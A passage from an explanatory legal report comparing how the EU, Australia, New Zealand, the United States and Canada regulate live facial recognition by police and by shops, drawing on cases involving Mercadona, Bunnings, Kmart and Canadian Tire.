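The list can include more people than the word "individual" suggests. If police learn that a terrorist group plans an attack at a particular time and place, but not who will carry it out, the Commission would let them search for all the group's known members. Neither Article 5 nor this example sets a maximum number of people.

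A short list also makes false alerts much rarer. By the scaling rule, if the list held 18,000 images, the Corsight software at threshold 55 would raise about 18 false alerts among 100,000 passers-by. If the list held a single photograph, the chance of any false alert in the same crowd would be about 1 in 1,000. A close relative of the suspect, like Shaun Thompson, would still be at higher risk. But the legal limit on whom police may look for would probably improve accuracy more than a modest upgrade to the software would.

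### Approval for each search

Article 5 does not itself give any police force permission to scan. Several things have to happen before officers can start:

1. The country must pass a law that allows live use. It can adopt all, some or none of the exceptions, and can set stricter limits.
2. The police must assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
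3. A court or an independent authority must approve each use after considering whether it is necessary and proportionate.

In an emergency, police can start using live facial recognition without approval, but they must request approval from a court or authority within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Police must report every use to the national data protection authority and a market regulator. They may not rely on an alert alone to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

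The approving authority must be independent of the investigation. The Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a public prosecutor who had taken part in an investigation was not independent enough to approve access to data. The senior police officers who approve deployments in London would presumably not qualify either.

Under EU law, police may install cameras capable of facial recognition at a railway station, but they need fresh approval each time they switch on the identification. Fixed cameras like those in Croydon could therefore stay in place, but a court would have to approve each search.

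Because the exceptions require national legislation, the rules can differ greatly between countries. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that each national law must specify which exceptions it adopts, which of the listed crimes it covers and who approves each use. Criminal sentences also vary, so a search for the same suspect could be lawful in one country and unlawful in a neighbouring one. In a country that has not passed such a law, the ban on police use has no working exceptions.

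A bigger gap is that the ban covers only live searches. Police can record a crowd and identify people in the footage later, subject to separate safeguards. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?*, a legal commentary published by Verfassungsblog (2024), starts from this distinction. The Commission says that a delay is long enough to take a search outside the ban at least when the person has probably left the place, which stops police from evading the ban by waiting a few seconds. But a protester may be just as worried about being identified the next morning as during the protest.

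### Why the ban does not cover a supermarket

The EU AI Act's ban on real-time facial recognition for law enforcement covers publicly accessible spaces, which include shops. It doesn't apply to an ordinary supermarket system, because the Act defines law enforcement as work done by the authorities or on their behalf, and a supermarket that looks for shoplifters is acting on its own behalf to protect its staff and stock.

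The exemption depends on who controls the search. If the police ask a shopping centre to scan faces on their behalf, and direct and supervise the work, the ban applies as if the police ran the cameras themselves. The table shows how the rules would treat different searches in the same shopping centre.

| Search | Position under Article 5 |
|---|---|
| Police scan for wanted people in general | Banned |
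| Police scan for a known shoplifter | Banned |
| Police scan for a murder suspect they expect to be there | Possible, with a national law and approval |
| The centre scans for a suspect under police direction | Same rules as for the police |
| The centre scans for shoplifters on its own behalf | Outside the ban, but the GDPR applies |
| Police search recorded footage later | Outside the ban, with separate safeguards |

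*Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), includes mobile police cameras used to look for wanted people in a shopping mall in its list of banned uses. This is almost the same example as the one in the top row.

A service like the one Facewatch plans in Britain, which would alert the police to serious offenders, is harder to classify. If a company chose the list and sent alerts on its own initiative, it would probably be acting for itself rather than for the police. The police could then receive an alert about a shoplifter from a scan they could not lawfully run themselves. The more the police influenced the list or the response, the more likely it is that the ban would apply.

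### What does apply to a shop

Article 9 of the GDPR generally bans using biometric data to identify people, and British shops face the same ban. As in Britain, the two main exceptions for a shop are explicit consent and a substantial public interest that EU or national law recognises.

The AI Act leaves this rule in place. According to its recital 39, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, national authorities have already prohibited some remote biometric identification outside law enforcement. A shop's system is therefore not lawful just because Article 5 doesn't ban it.

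The Act adds its own duties because it classes a shop's live system as "high-risk". Suppliers will have to meet requirements on accuracy, risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and the businesses that use their systems will have duties too. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it, although the law can relax this rule for some uses. A small shop with one person at the till could hardly comply. Foodstuffs North Island had a similar rule in its New Zealand trial.

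These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for biometric systems, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act also has a grace period for some systems already on the market, so even after that date some shops may be able to use systems that don't meet the new standards. Until the duties start, the GDPR is the main legal limit on shops' use of facial recognition.

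### Mercadona's list of convicted offenders

Spain's data protection authority tested that limit in a case against Mercadona, a large supermarket chain. The company had used live facial recognition in 48 shops for several months, according to Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR*. It was looking for people with criminal convictions or restraining orders, particularly for attacks on its staff or other incidents in its stores. The cameras scanned everyone who came in, including children and employees.

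This list was much better founded than most of the shop lists described so far. Courts had convicted the people on it or issued restraining orders against them, whereas Facewatch can list someone based on a shop's witness statement. ITPro's *Supermarket chain faces GDPR probe over facial recognition system* reports that Mercadona also promised to delete other customers' footage after 0.3 seconds.

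In July 2021 the Spanish data protection authority found that Mercadona had no valid legal ground for its facial recognition system and fined the company €2.52 million. The authority also criticised the company's risk assessment for leaving out risks to employees, according to the National Law Review's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR*. The fine would have been €3.15 million if Mercadona had not paid voluntarily.

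A more accurate system would not have solved either problem. The decision also weakens Facewatch's argument, drawn from *Bridges*, that scanning a customer hardly matters if the shop deletes the data at once. Under Article 9, a shop needs an exception before it scans anyone, however soon it deletes the data.

### The Dutch supermarket warning

The Dutch data protection authority reached a similar conclusion about a Jumbo supermarket in Alphen aan den Rijn, where a camera at the entrance compared every visitor with a database of people banned from the store. According to Computable, a Dutch technology news site, the owner said the system was meant to protect customers and staff and prevent theft, and that it erased other customers' faces within seconds. The owner had switched the system off about a year earlier but wanted to use it again.

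The authority gave the supermarket a formal warning. It said that visitors would have to give explicit consent and that walking in did not count as consent, according to Security Management's *Supermarkt op de vingers getikt om camera die bezoekers registreerde*. That requirement makes the system useless against thieves, who would refuse. It is also hard to see how a camera could leave out customers who refused, since it has to detect a face before identifying it.

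Dutch law has a security exception, but the Dutch data protection authority (AP) reads it narrowly. Security Management's *AP geeft antwoord op prangende juridische vragen over gezichtsherkenning* reports the AP's general guidance that facial recognition is illegal in most cases. Its example of the exception is the security of dangerous substances, a much stronger reason than protecting a supermarket's stock.

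The authority also wrote to supermarkets about the rules in June 2020. A minister said in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that they knew of no supermarket that had used the technology since. This is weak evidence of compliance, because a shop can easily use facial recognition with a camera that looks ordinary. An undated report, Security Management's *Forse toename camera's met gezichtsherkenning*, describes growing numbers of complaints about facial recognition cameras, including in shops, and an authority that lacks the capacity to deal with them.

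### Whether shops have less room than the police

The Spanish and Dutch decisions suggest that European law restricts shops more than the police, although the AI Act looks much tougher on the police because it lists their use as a prohibited practice and leaves out private use. In a country that has adopted the Act's exceptions, police can ask a judge for permission to search a shopping centre for a murder suspect. Mercadona, with its list of convicted offenders, and the Jumbo store, with its list of banned customers, had no comparable way to get permission.

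In a country without a national law on police use, shops have more freedom to use facial recognition than the police do. The police there can't run a live search at all, while a shop can use facial recognition with customers who volunteer, although this doesn't help it catch thieves.

Governments could also let shops use facial recognition more widely. The GDPR lets a country recognise a substantial public interest in its own law, as Britain has done, provided that the law is proportionate and protects people's rights. A government that wanted supermarkets to scan for violent offenders could try to write such a law. It could not add shoplifting to the crimes for which police may scan, because the AI Act sets that list for the whole EU. The limit on the police is therefore harder to loosen, even if shops currently have fewer lawful uses.

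In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that authorities had been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2025 but had not announced any action. But data protection authorities have already fined private companies. The Dutch authority, for example, rejected fighting crime as a lawful basis in a case about Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from pictures on the internet. Clearview's business was very different from a shop's, but a retailer would have the same difficulty using a general interest in preventing crime as a legal ground.

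A Spanish decision from November 2025 suggests that facial recognition needs a strong justification even when people volunteer for it. The data protection authority fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002, about four times Mercadona's fine, for its use of facial recognition on passengers. It found that Aena had not properly assessed the risks beforehand or shown that biometric data was necessary and proportionate, according to Spain in English (2025). Aena contests the fine and says passengers gave informed and voluntary consent. The company cannot restart the system until it completes a lawful assessment, according to The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025).

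The case was about faulty preparation, so it doesn't show that consent can never work. But a supermarket that scans people without their consent would have even more to justify.

### The Council of Europe's case against private use

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and includes Britain, openly favours police use over private use. Its *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021) interpret Convention 108, a data protection treaty with 55 member states. They advise governments, companies and other users, but have no legal force of their own.

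Under the guidelines, a private company needs each person's explicit, specific, free and informed consent. Consent is free only if the person has an easy alternative, such as a password or a badge. Walking past a camera is not consent. Companies should therefore use facial recognition only in "controlled" settings, where it works with the person's participation. They should not use it in places that people can freely enter or pass through, such as shopping centres, even for private security.

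In *Facial recognition* (2021), the Council of Europe calls for a law, rather than consent, to authorise police use because it thinks people can't freely consent to something an authority asks of them. The law should set clear criteria for watchlists, such as suspicion of severe offences. The police would have to show that both the list and the deployment, including its place and timing, were strictly necessary. They could use live facial recognition secretly only to prevent imminent and substantial risks to public security that they had documented in advance.

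On this reasoning, a public authority's basis in law is a safeguard that a company lacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which considers state use the greater danger, would answer that the same authority can arrest people. The Council partly shares that worry. It recommends a public debate about live use in freely accessible places, and a possible moratorium until a full analysis is complete.

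The consent rule would stop companies from searching for anyone who doesn't want to be found, and the Council evidently wants to leave those searches to public authorities.

### The 2021 call to ban both

Five months later, the EU's two data protection bodies asked lawmakers to ban both uses. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their joint opinion on the draft AI Act, announced in *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), they called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces. According to Computer Weekly, the ban would cover faces, voices, the way people walk and other signals "in any context".

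Their main reason was that remote identification "means the end of anonymity in those places". On this argument, it hardly matters who owns the camera, because people in a street or a shop lose their anonymity either way. The heads of the two bodies added that live facial recognition might threaten the "essence" of fundamental rights. Under EU law, no benefit can justify a measure that destroys the essence of a right. If they were right, judges' approval, short watchlists and better software would not be enough to justify its use.

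The EDPB and EDPS also wanted lawmakers to prohibit intrusive systems outright instead of classing them as high-risk, according to eucrim's *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on Commission's AI Proposal*. The final Act classed facial recognition in shops as high-risk and did not prohibit it.

Lawmakers judged that a few serious purposes could outweigh the risks if defined narrowly enough. The choice was a political compromise. In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, but its December deal with national governments did not include one, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*. A total ban would have stopped police searches for kidnapped children as well as scans for shoplifters. It would also have given shops a clear rule across the EU, instead of leaving them dependent on how each national authority interprets and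 enforces the GDPR.

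## Law in Australia, New Zealand and North America

In February 2026, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings persuaded a tribunal that it could scan everyone who entered its stores without asking for their consent. In a similar case, Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona for scanning its customers, even though Mercadona's list was much more formal than Bunnings' and consisted of people with convictions or restraining orders.

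### The Bunnings system

Bunnings used live facial recognition in more than 60 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. Its watchlist held a few hundred people it considered a risk because of proven or suspected violent or criminal behaviour. According to *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the pictures came from Bunnings' own CCTV and from state police. After an alert, an employee compared the flagged face with the watchlist picture, and staff could then remove the person or call the police.

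The system deleted unmatched faces after an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* by KWM, another law firm. The short list also reduced false alerts. By the scaling rule, a list of 300 images would produce about one-sixtieth as many as a police list of 18,000, with the same software, threshold and crowd.

Australia's Privacy Act treats a picture of a face as sensitive information if a company collects it for automated identification. The company normally needs the person's consent, but the Act makes exceptions for "permitted general situations". Bunnings relied on two of them. One covers a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety when getting consent is impracticable, and the other covers suspected unlawful activity. For both, the company must reasonably believe that collecting the information is necessary.

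### Why the Privacy Commissioner objected

Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled against Bunnings in 2024 over its use of facial recognition. The system had probably captured the faces of hundreds of thousands of people, and she found that it disproportionately interfered with the privacy of everyone who came in, "not just high-risk individuals". In *Bunnings breached Australians’ privacy with facial recognition tool*, the national privacy regulator's (OAIC) statement announcing the decision, she called facial recognition "the most intrusive option" and said that being helpful or convenient did not make its use justifiable.

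Kind also doubted that the system did enough good. It could recognise only people already on the list, who caused a small part of the stores' security problems, and a face mask could defeat it. In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, Kind explained that the number of customers affected matters when a retailer weighs the benefits against the intrusion. She thought scanning so many innocent people counted heavily against the system.

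Bunnings responded by releasing a montage of CCTV footage of attacks on its staff, and asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to consider the case afresh.

### Why the tribunal disagreed

On 4 February 2026 the tribunal ruled that Bunnings had not needed consent. It used the same three factors as Kind (suitability, alternatives and proportionality) but disagreed with her about what the system was for.

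Kind had judged the system against all crime in the stores. The tribunal accepted Bunnings's narrower aim of stopping known offenders from offending again. The choice of aim greatly affected whether the system was suitable, because it can't recognise first-time thieves and so works poorly against theft in general, though it may work well against repeat theft.

The evidence supported both views. Bunnings's national security manager conceded that people outside the database committed the "vast majority" of incidents, according to Information Age's *Bunnings gets go ahead for facial surveillance*. But Bunnings calculated that the top 10 per cent of offenders caused at least 66 per cent of its losses from theft. The two claims are compatible if a few people steal a great deal. However, the second is weaker evidence for facial recognition than it looks, because the worst offenders by value could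 include people who stole one expensive load and never returned.

The tribunal also accepted that removing known offenders early led to fewer violent incidents than confronting them after a theft or threat. Staff felt safer, and the human check adequately reduced the risk of acting on a false match. KWM adds that the system's many matches and alerts supported Bunnings's belief that it worked. However, the number of alerts does not show how many were correct.

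The tribunal found that no other security measure could identify repeat offenders in the same way. It reasoned that facial recognition was effective because it could check nearly everyone who entered. Kind's main objection, that the system scanned everyone, therefore became part of the justification. The argument is somewhat circular, because if the aim is to pick out a few hundred people from all the customers, only a system that checks every customer can achieve it.

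Bunnings stores also differ from most shops. They are large and have several entrances, customers can drive into them, and the shelves hold axes and screwdrivers that people can use as weapons.

The tribunal called the intrusion on privacy significant but considered it proportionate to the danger. The manager of the Box Hill store, in Melbourne, described threatening or abusive behaviour every two to three days, and a manager at Broadmeadows estimated about one such incident a day. Several safeguards limited the effect on privacy: the system deleted unmatched data almost at once, nobody could rebuild a face from a template, and hackers had little chance of stealing the data.

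The tribunal asked only whether Bunnings could reasonably have believed that facial recognition was necessary, not whether it objectively was. It took "necessary" to mean more than helpful but less than essential. Reasonable people could still agree with Kind on the same evidence.

Bunnings lost on most of the other issues. It had argued that it did not collect unmatched faces because the system held them so briefly, but the tribunal found that holding them in a computer's memory for even a few milliseconds counts as collection. Its privacy poster did not mention facial recognition, and a notice at the entrance said only that video surveillance "may include" it. Bunnings objected that more openness would have tipped off offenders, but the tribunal replied that a clear warning can deter them. The tribunal also criticised the company for starting to use the system without a formal, documented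 assessment of the privacy risks.

### How far the ruling reaches

Several law firms read the decision narrowly. In *Learnings from the Bunnings FRT appeal* (2026), Holding Redlich expects that most other businesses will still need consent. Gilbert + Tobin warns against treating the result as general approval, because it depended on the particular system and stores. Kind did not appeal. In a statement for the OAIC, she told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light".

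In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, fears a much wider effect, arguing that the right to refuse now depends on what the company believes it needs and that employers and schools could use the same reasoning about safety. Squire Patton Boggs, in *Bunnings v OAIC*, also thinks the decision could reach beyond shops, but presents this as an opportunity for clients. The firm's example is a large open-air market, where vehicles come and go and stallholders use tools that could be weapons.

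The two sides focus on different parts of the ruling. Bunnings's circumstances are unusual, but the test of reasonable belief is fairly easy to meet for any company that has kept good records of violence and compared the alternatives. Vladimirova goes too far in suggesting that a company needs only a "risk-management narrative based on personal statements", since the tribunal also had security experts' opinions and the company's records. But Vladimirova is right that customers' wishes played no part in the exception.

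Supermarkets may show which reading is correct. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) reported in September on trials by Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two largest supermarket chains. Supermarkets sell knives, but customers can't drive into them or easily avoid them. Kind's *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society* had already raised the question of whether people must visit a place in daily life, as they do a supermarket or pharmacy.

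Bunnings plans to bring back facial recognition from early 2027, starting in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) reports that privacy experts warn the national rollout sets a dangerous precedent.

### Kmart and refund fraud

The discount chain Kmart used facial recognition for a less serious problem and in a much less targeted way. It ran the system in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022, mainly to catch people seeking refunds for goods they had not bought. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, found that this broke the law.

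Cameras took five or six pictures of each customer at the entrance and again at the returns counter. The system compared the face at the counter with the stores' shared list of suspected fraudsters. It also searched the stored faces of everyone who had recently entered that store. If a refund request looked suspicious, staff could find the footage of the customer arriving, presumably to see whether they had brought the item with them.

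The second search had no watchlist in the usual sense, because it could match any recent customer. It was also why the cameras had to cover the entrance, since a single camera at the returns counter would have been enough to check for suspected fraudsters.

| | Bunnings | Kmart |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop repeat violence and theft | Stop fraudulent refunds |
| Faces searched | A few hundred listed people | Suspected fraudsters, and everyone who had recently entered the store |
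| Unmatched faces | Deleted in milliseconds | Kept for later searches |
| Alternatives | None that could identify repeat offenders, according to the tribunal | Several, according to the Commissioner |
| Current position | Allowed without consent | Not allowed, but under review |

Kind considered the system only partly suitable. Kmart knew of five ways to commit refund fraud without acceptable proof of purchase, and facial recognition could not deal with all of them. The fraud it prevented was small compared with both the estimated total and Kmart's annual revenue of 9.2 billion Australian dollars.

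Kmart argued that an alternative to facial recognition should count only if it was equally effective. Kind rejected this because shops usually combine several security measures, so no single one has to be sufficient on its own. Kmart could have moved the returns counter to the entrance, tagged its goods electronically, or asked for a receipt and photo identification. In August 2024 it started requiring proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns. Kmart says the new rule has made customers much more aggressive, which is hard on staff. But Kind pointed out that refusing a refund can cause a confrontation whichever method detects the fraud.

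The company also had no record of comparing these options beforehand, although its own standards required it to. Kind concluded that the company could not reasonably have believed it was proportionate to scan many thousands of people to find a far smaller number of fraudsters.

Kmart has asked the tribunal to review Kind's decision, and the OAIC expects hearings in early 2027. The Bunnings ruling has a special status, so the tribunal's non-judicial members must generally take it into account in similar cases. That may not help Kmart much, because its system kept innocent customers' faces and addressed financial loss more than violence, and Kind found several less intrusive alternatives.

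### The regulator's 2026 guidance

The OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), guidance updated in July, draws on the Bunnings ruling to advise other retailers. It says scanning everyone may be proportionate for serious unlawful activity, such as significant theft and violence by repeat offenders, but not for less serious activity without violence or a pattern of misconduct. Before using facial recognition, a retailer should consider good CCTV, guards, staff training, and court orders against known offenders where available.

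A chain may assess several stores together only if they are substantially similar, and it must consider differences in their layout, goods and history of threats. It can't justify facial recognition at its most dangerous store and then install it everywhere. For accuracy, the guidance calls for a trial, regular testing and a way to check what proportion of the system's matches are correct. An accuracy claim from a supplier or a police force would not be enough.

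Parliament can also set rules for a particular industry. South Australia requires venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines to use facial recognition to exclude people barred from gambling. No such law covers ordinary shops. In 2023 the government promised new privacy protections for facial recognition, but it has yet to introduce them, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers.

Australian law therefore distinguishes between shops' uses of facial recognition mainly by the harm the shops are trying to prevent. The number of innocent people scanned also matters, but it didn't outweigh the danger at Bunnings. The rules also depend on who operates the system. The Privacy Act has a separate exception for enforcement bodies, and its rules for companies don't cover state authorities such as state police.

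Western Australia's police are running a trial of live facial recognition in public places. Kelly (2026) reports in *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail* that the Australian Retail Council, an industry body, welcomed the trial as a step towards protecting shop workers. The trial's results, like the British police figures, may not carry over to shops.

The council also cites a poll in which 81 per cent of people supported using the technology to identify anyone who had threatened retail staff with a weapon. In the regulator's survey, 45 per cent considered facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks they face, up from 27 per cent in 2023. Many people may hold both opinions, because the first poll's question mentions the offender but not the scanning of everyone else.

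### New Zealand's code

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner issued specific rules for biometric systems, the Biometric Processing Privacy Code, in 2025. The code took effect that November, but organisations that already used biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. The Commissioner's decision to accept the Foodstuffs supermarket trial came before the code and applied the general Privacy Act.

Under the code, a shop needs a lawful purpose and must show that facial recognition is effective for that purpose. It must also show that it could not reasonably achieve the same result with less risk to privacy. It needs suitable safeguards and must tell people clearly that it is collecting their biometric information, and why.

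The shop must then show that the scanning is proportionate, taking into account the effects on Māori. Under the code, a benefit to the public has to outweigh the privacy risk, whereas a benefit to the organisation alone has to outweigh it substantially. Protecting staff and customers from violence would probably count as a public benefit, but a shop that only wanted to reduce stock losses might have to meet the higher standard.

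A shop can run a limited trial before it has proved the system is effective. Squire Patton Boggs see a similarity with the Bunnings ruling, which also gave a company some room to act on a reasonable belief without proof. But a trial should produce evidence that the regulator can check, whereas a reasonable belief may rest on managers' experience.

The code covers public bodies as well as businesses, so its rules depend less on who operates the system than on its purpose, the risk to the people scanned and who benefits.

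### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition by shops or police. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company, as it did against Rite Aid, but only after deciding that the company has behaved unfairly. Most specific rules come from states and cities, and these rules vary widely.

| Place | Businesses | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written consent before a face scan | Not covered by the consent law |
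| Portland, Oregon | Banned in places open to the public, with a few exceptions | Banned for city agencies, including the police |
| New York City | A clear sign at customer entrances | Not covered by the sign law |
| Washington State | The 2017 biometrics law exempts the prevention of shoplifting | A warrant for live identification, with exceptions such as emergencies |

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent, which makes it very hard for a shop to scan everyone who enters. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any further harm. Under a 2024 amendment, a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way owes damages for one violation rather than for every scan. Regular customers can therefore claim much less than before, but a busy shop could still owe damages to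 thousands of people.

New York City's law, in force since 2021, lets a shop scan customers without their consent if it puts up a sign. It also bans businesses from selling biometric information or sharing it for anything of value. That ban might hinder a paid service that passes faces between shops, as Facewatch does in Britain, but it would not affect a list that a shop keeps to itself.

Washington State distinguishes most sharply between shops and police. Its 2017 law on commercial biometrics exempts security purposes, which expressly include preventing shoplifting. A 2020 law generally requires state and local agencies to get a warrant before they use facial recognition to identify people in real time.

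Many American limits on police use of facial recognition restrict what officers may do after a match. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after software matched his driving licence photograph to security footage of a theft from a watch shop. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit officers may not arrest someone based on a facial recognition match alone and must look for independent evidence.

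They also may not put someone in a photo lineup solely because of a match. This limit matters because lineup experiments by Argueta and colleagues suggest that a witness may choose the lookalike the software found.

A rule that police may use a match only as a lead works better for retrospective searches than for live alerts. A detective can spend days checking an alibi, but an officer in the street has to decide within moments whether to stop someone. The rule also doesn't protect customers whom shops turn away, because a shop can refuse entry without the evidence needed for an arrest.

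American law distinguishes the two uses mainly by who operates the system, but states disagree about whether businesses or police need tighter limits. Illinois's consent law restricts only businesses, while Washington State gives shops more freedom than the police. Portland bans both shops and the police from using facial recognition.

### Canada

Canadian regulators have been much less willing than the Australian tribunal to let shops scan customers without consent. In their best-known case, which did not involve theft, the federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners found in 2020 that the property company Cadillac Fairview had put cameras inside information kiosks at 12 shopping centres. The cameras captured about five million images of visitors, and software estimated their age and sex.

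Cadillac Fairview said it was not trying to identify anyone and that stickers on the doors referred visitors to its privacy policy. The commissioners found that visitors had not given meaningful consent, because people looking up a shop on a map would not expect a hidden camera to analyse their faces.

In 2023, British Columbia's commissioner considered a case more like Bunnings. Several Canadian Tire stores, which sell hardware and household goods, had compared the faces of everyone who entered with pictures of people involved in earlier incidents, to prevent theft and protect staff. The commissioner found that the stores had not given proper notice or obtained consent, and that even with consent their purpose would not have justified collecting such sensitive information. The stores had not shown that the systems worked well enough, and they could have used less intrusive measures such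 as guards.

The Australian tribunal asked whether Bunnings could reasonably have thought the technology necessary, while the British Columbia commissioner judged for himself whether the stores' use was reasonable. The different legal tests may explain the opposite results as much as the levels of violence do.

In 2025, before the system had started, Quebec's regulator stopped the grocery chain Metro from using a biometric database to recognise suspected shoplifters without express consent.

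Canada has separate federal privacy laws for government bodies and for companies, but the police can't always avoid the limits by using a company's data. In 2021 the federal commissioner found that the national police force, the RCMP, had broken the law by using Clearview AI's face search engine, because Clearview had collected the pictures unlawfully. The RCMP disputed that it had to check whether its supplier had followed the law. If Canadian shops began sending alerts to the police, then under the commissioner's reasoning the police would also have to consider whether the shops' scanning was legal.

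In the Canadian shop cases, commissioners have given most weight to shops collecting sensitive data from large numbers of people without their consent. A serious purpose such as staff safety counts in a shop's favour, but it has not removed the need for consent.
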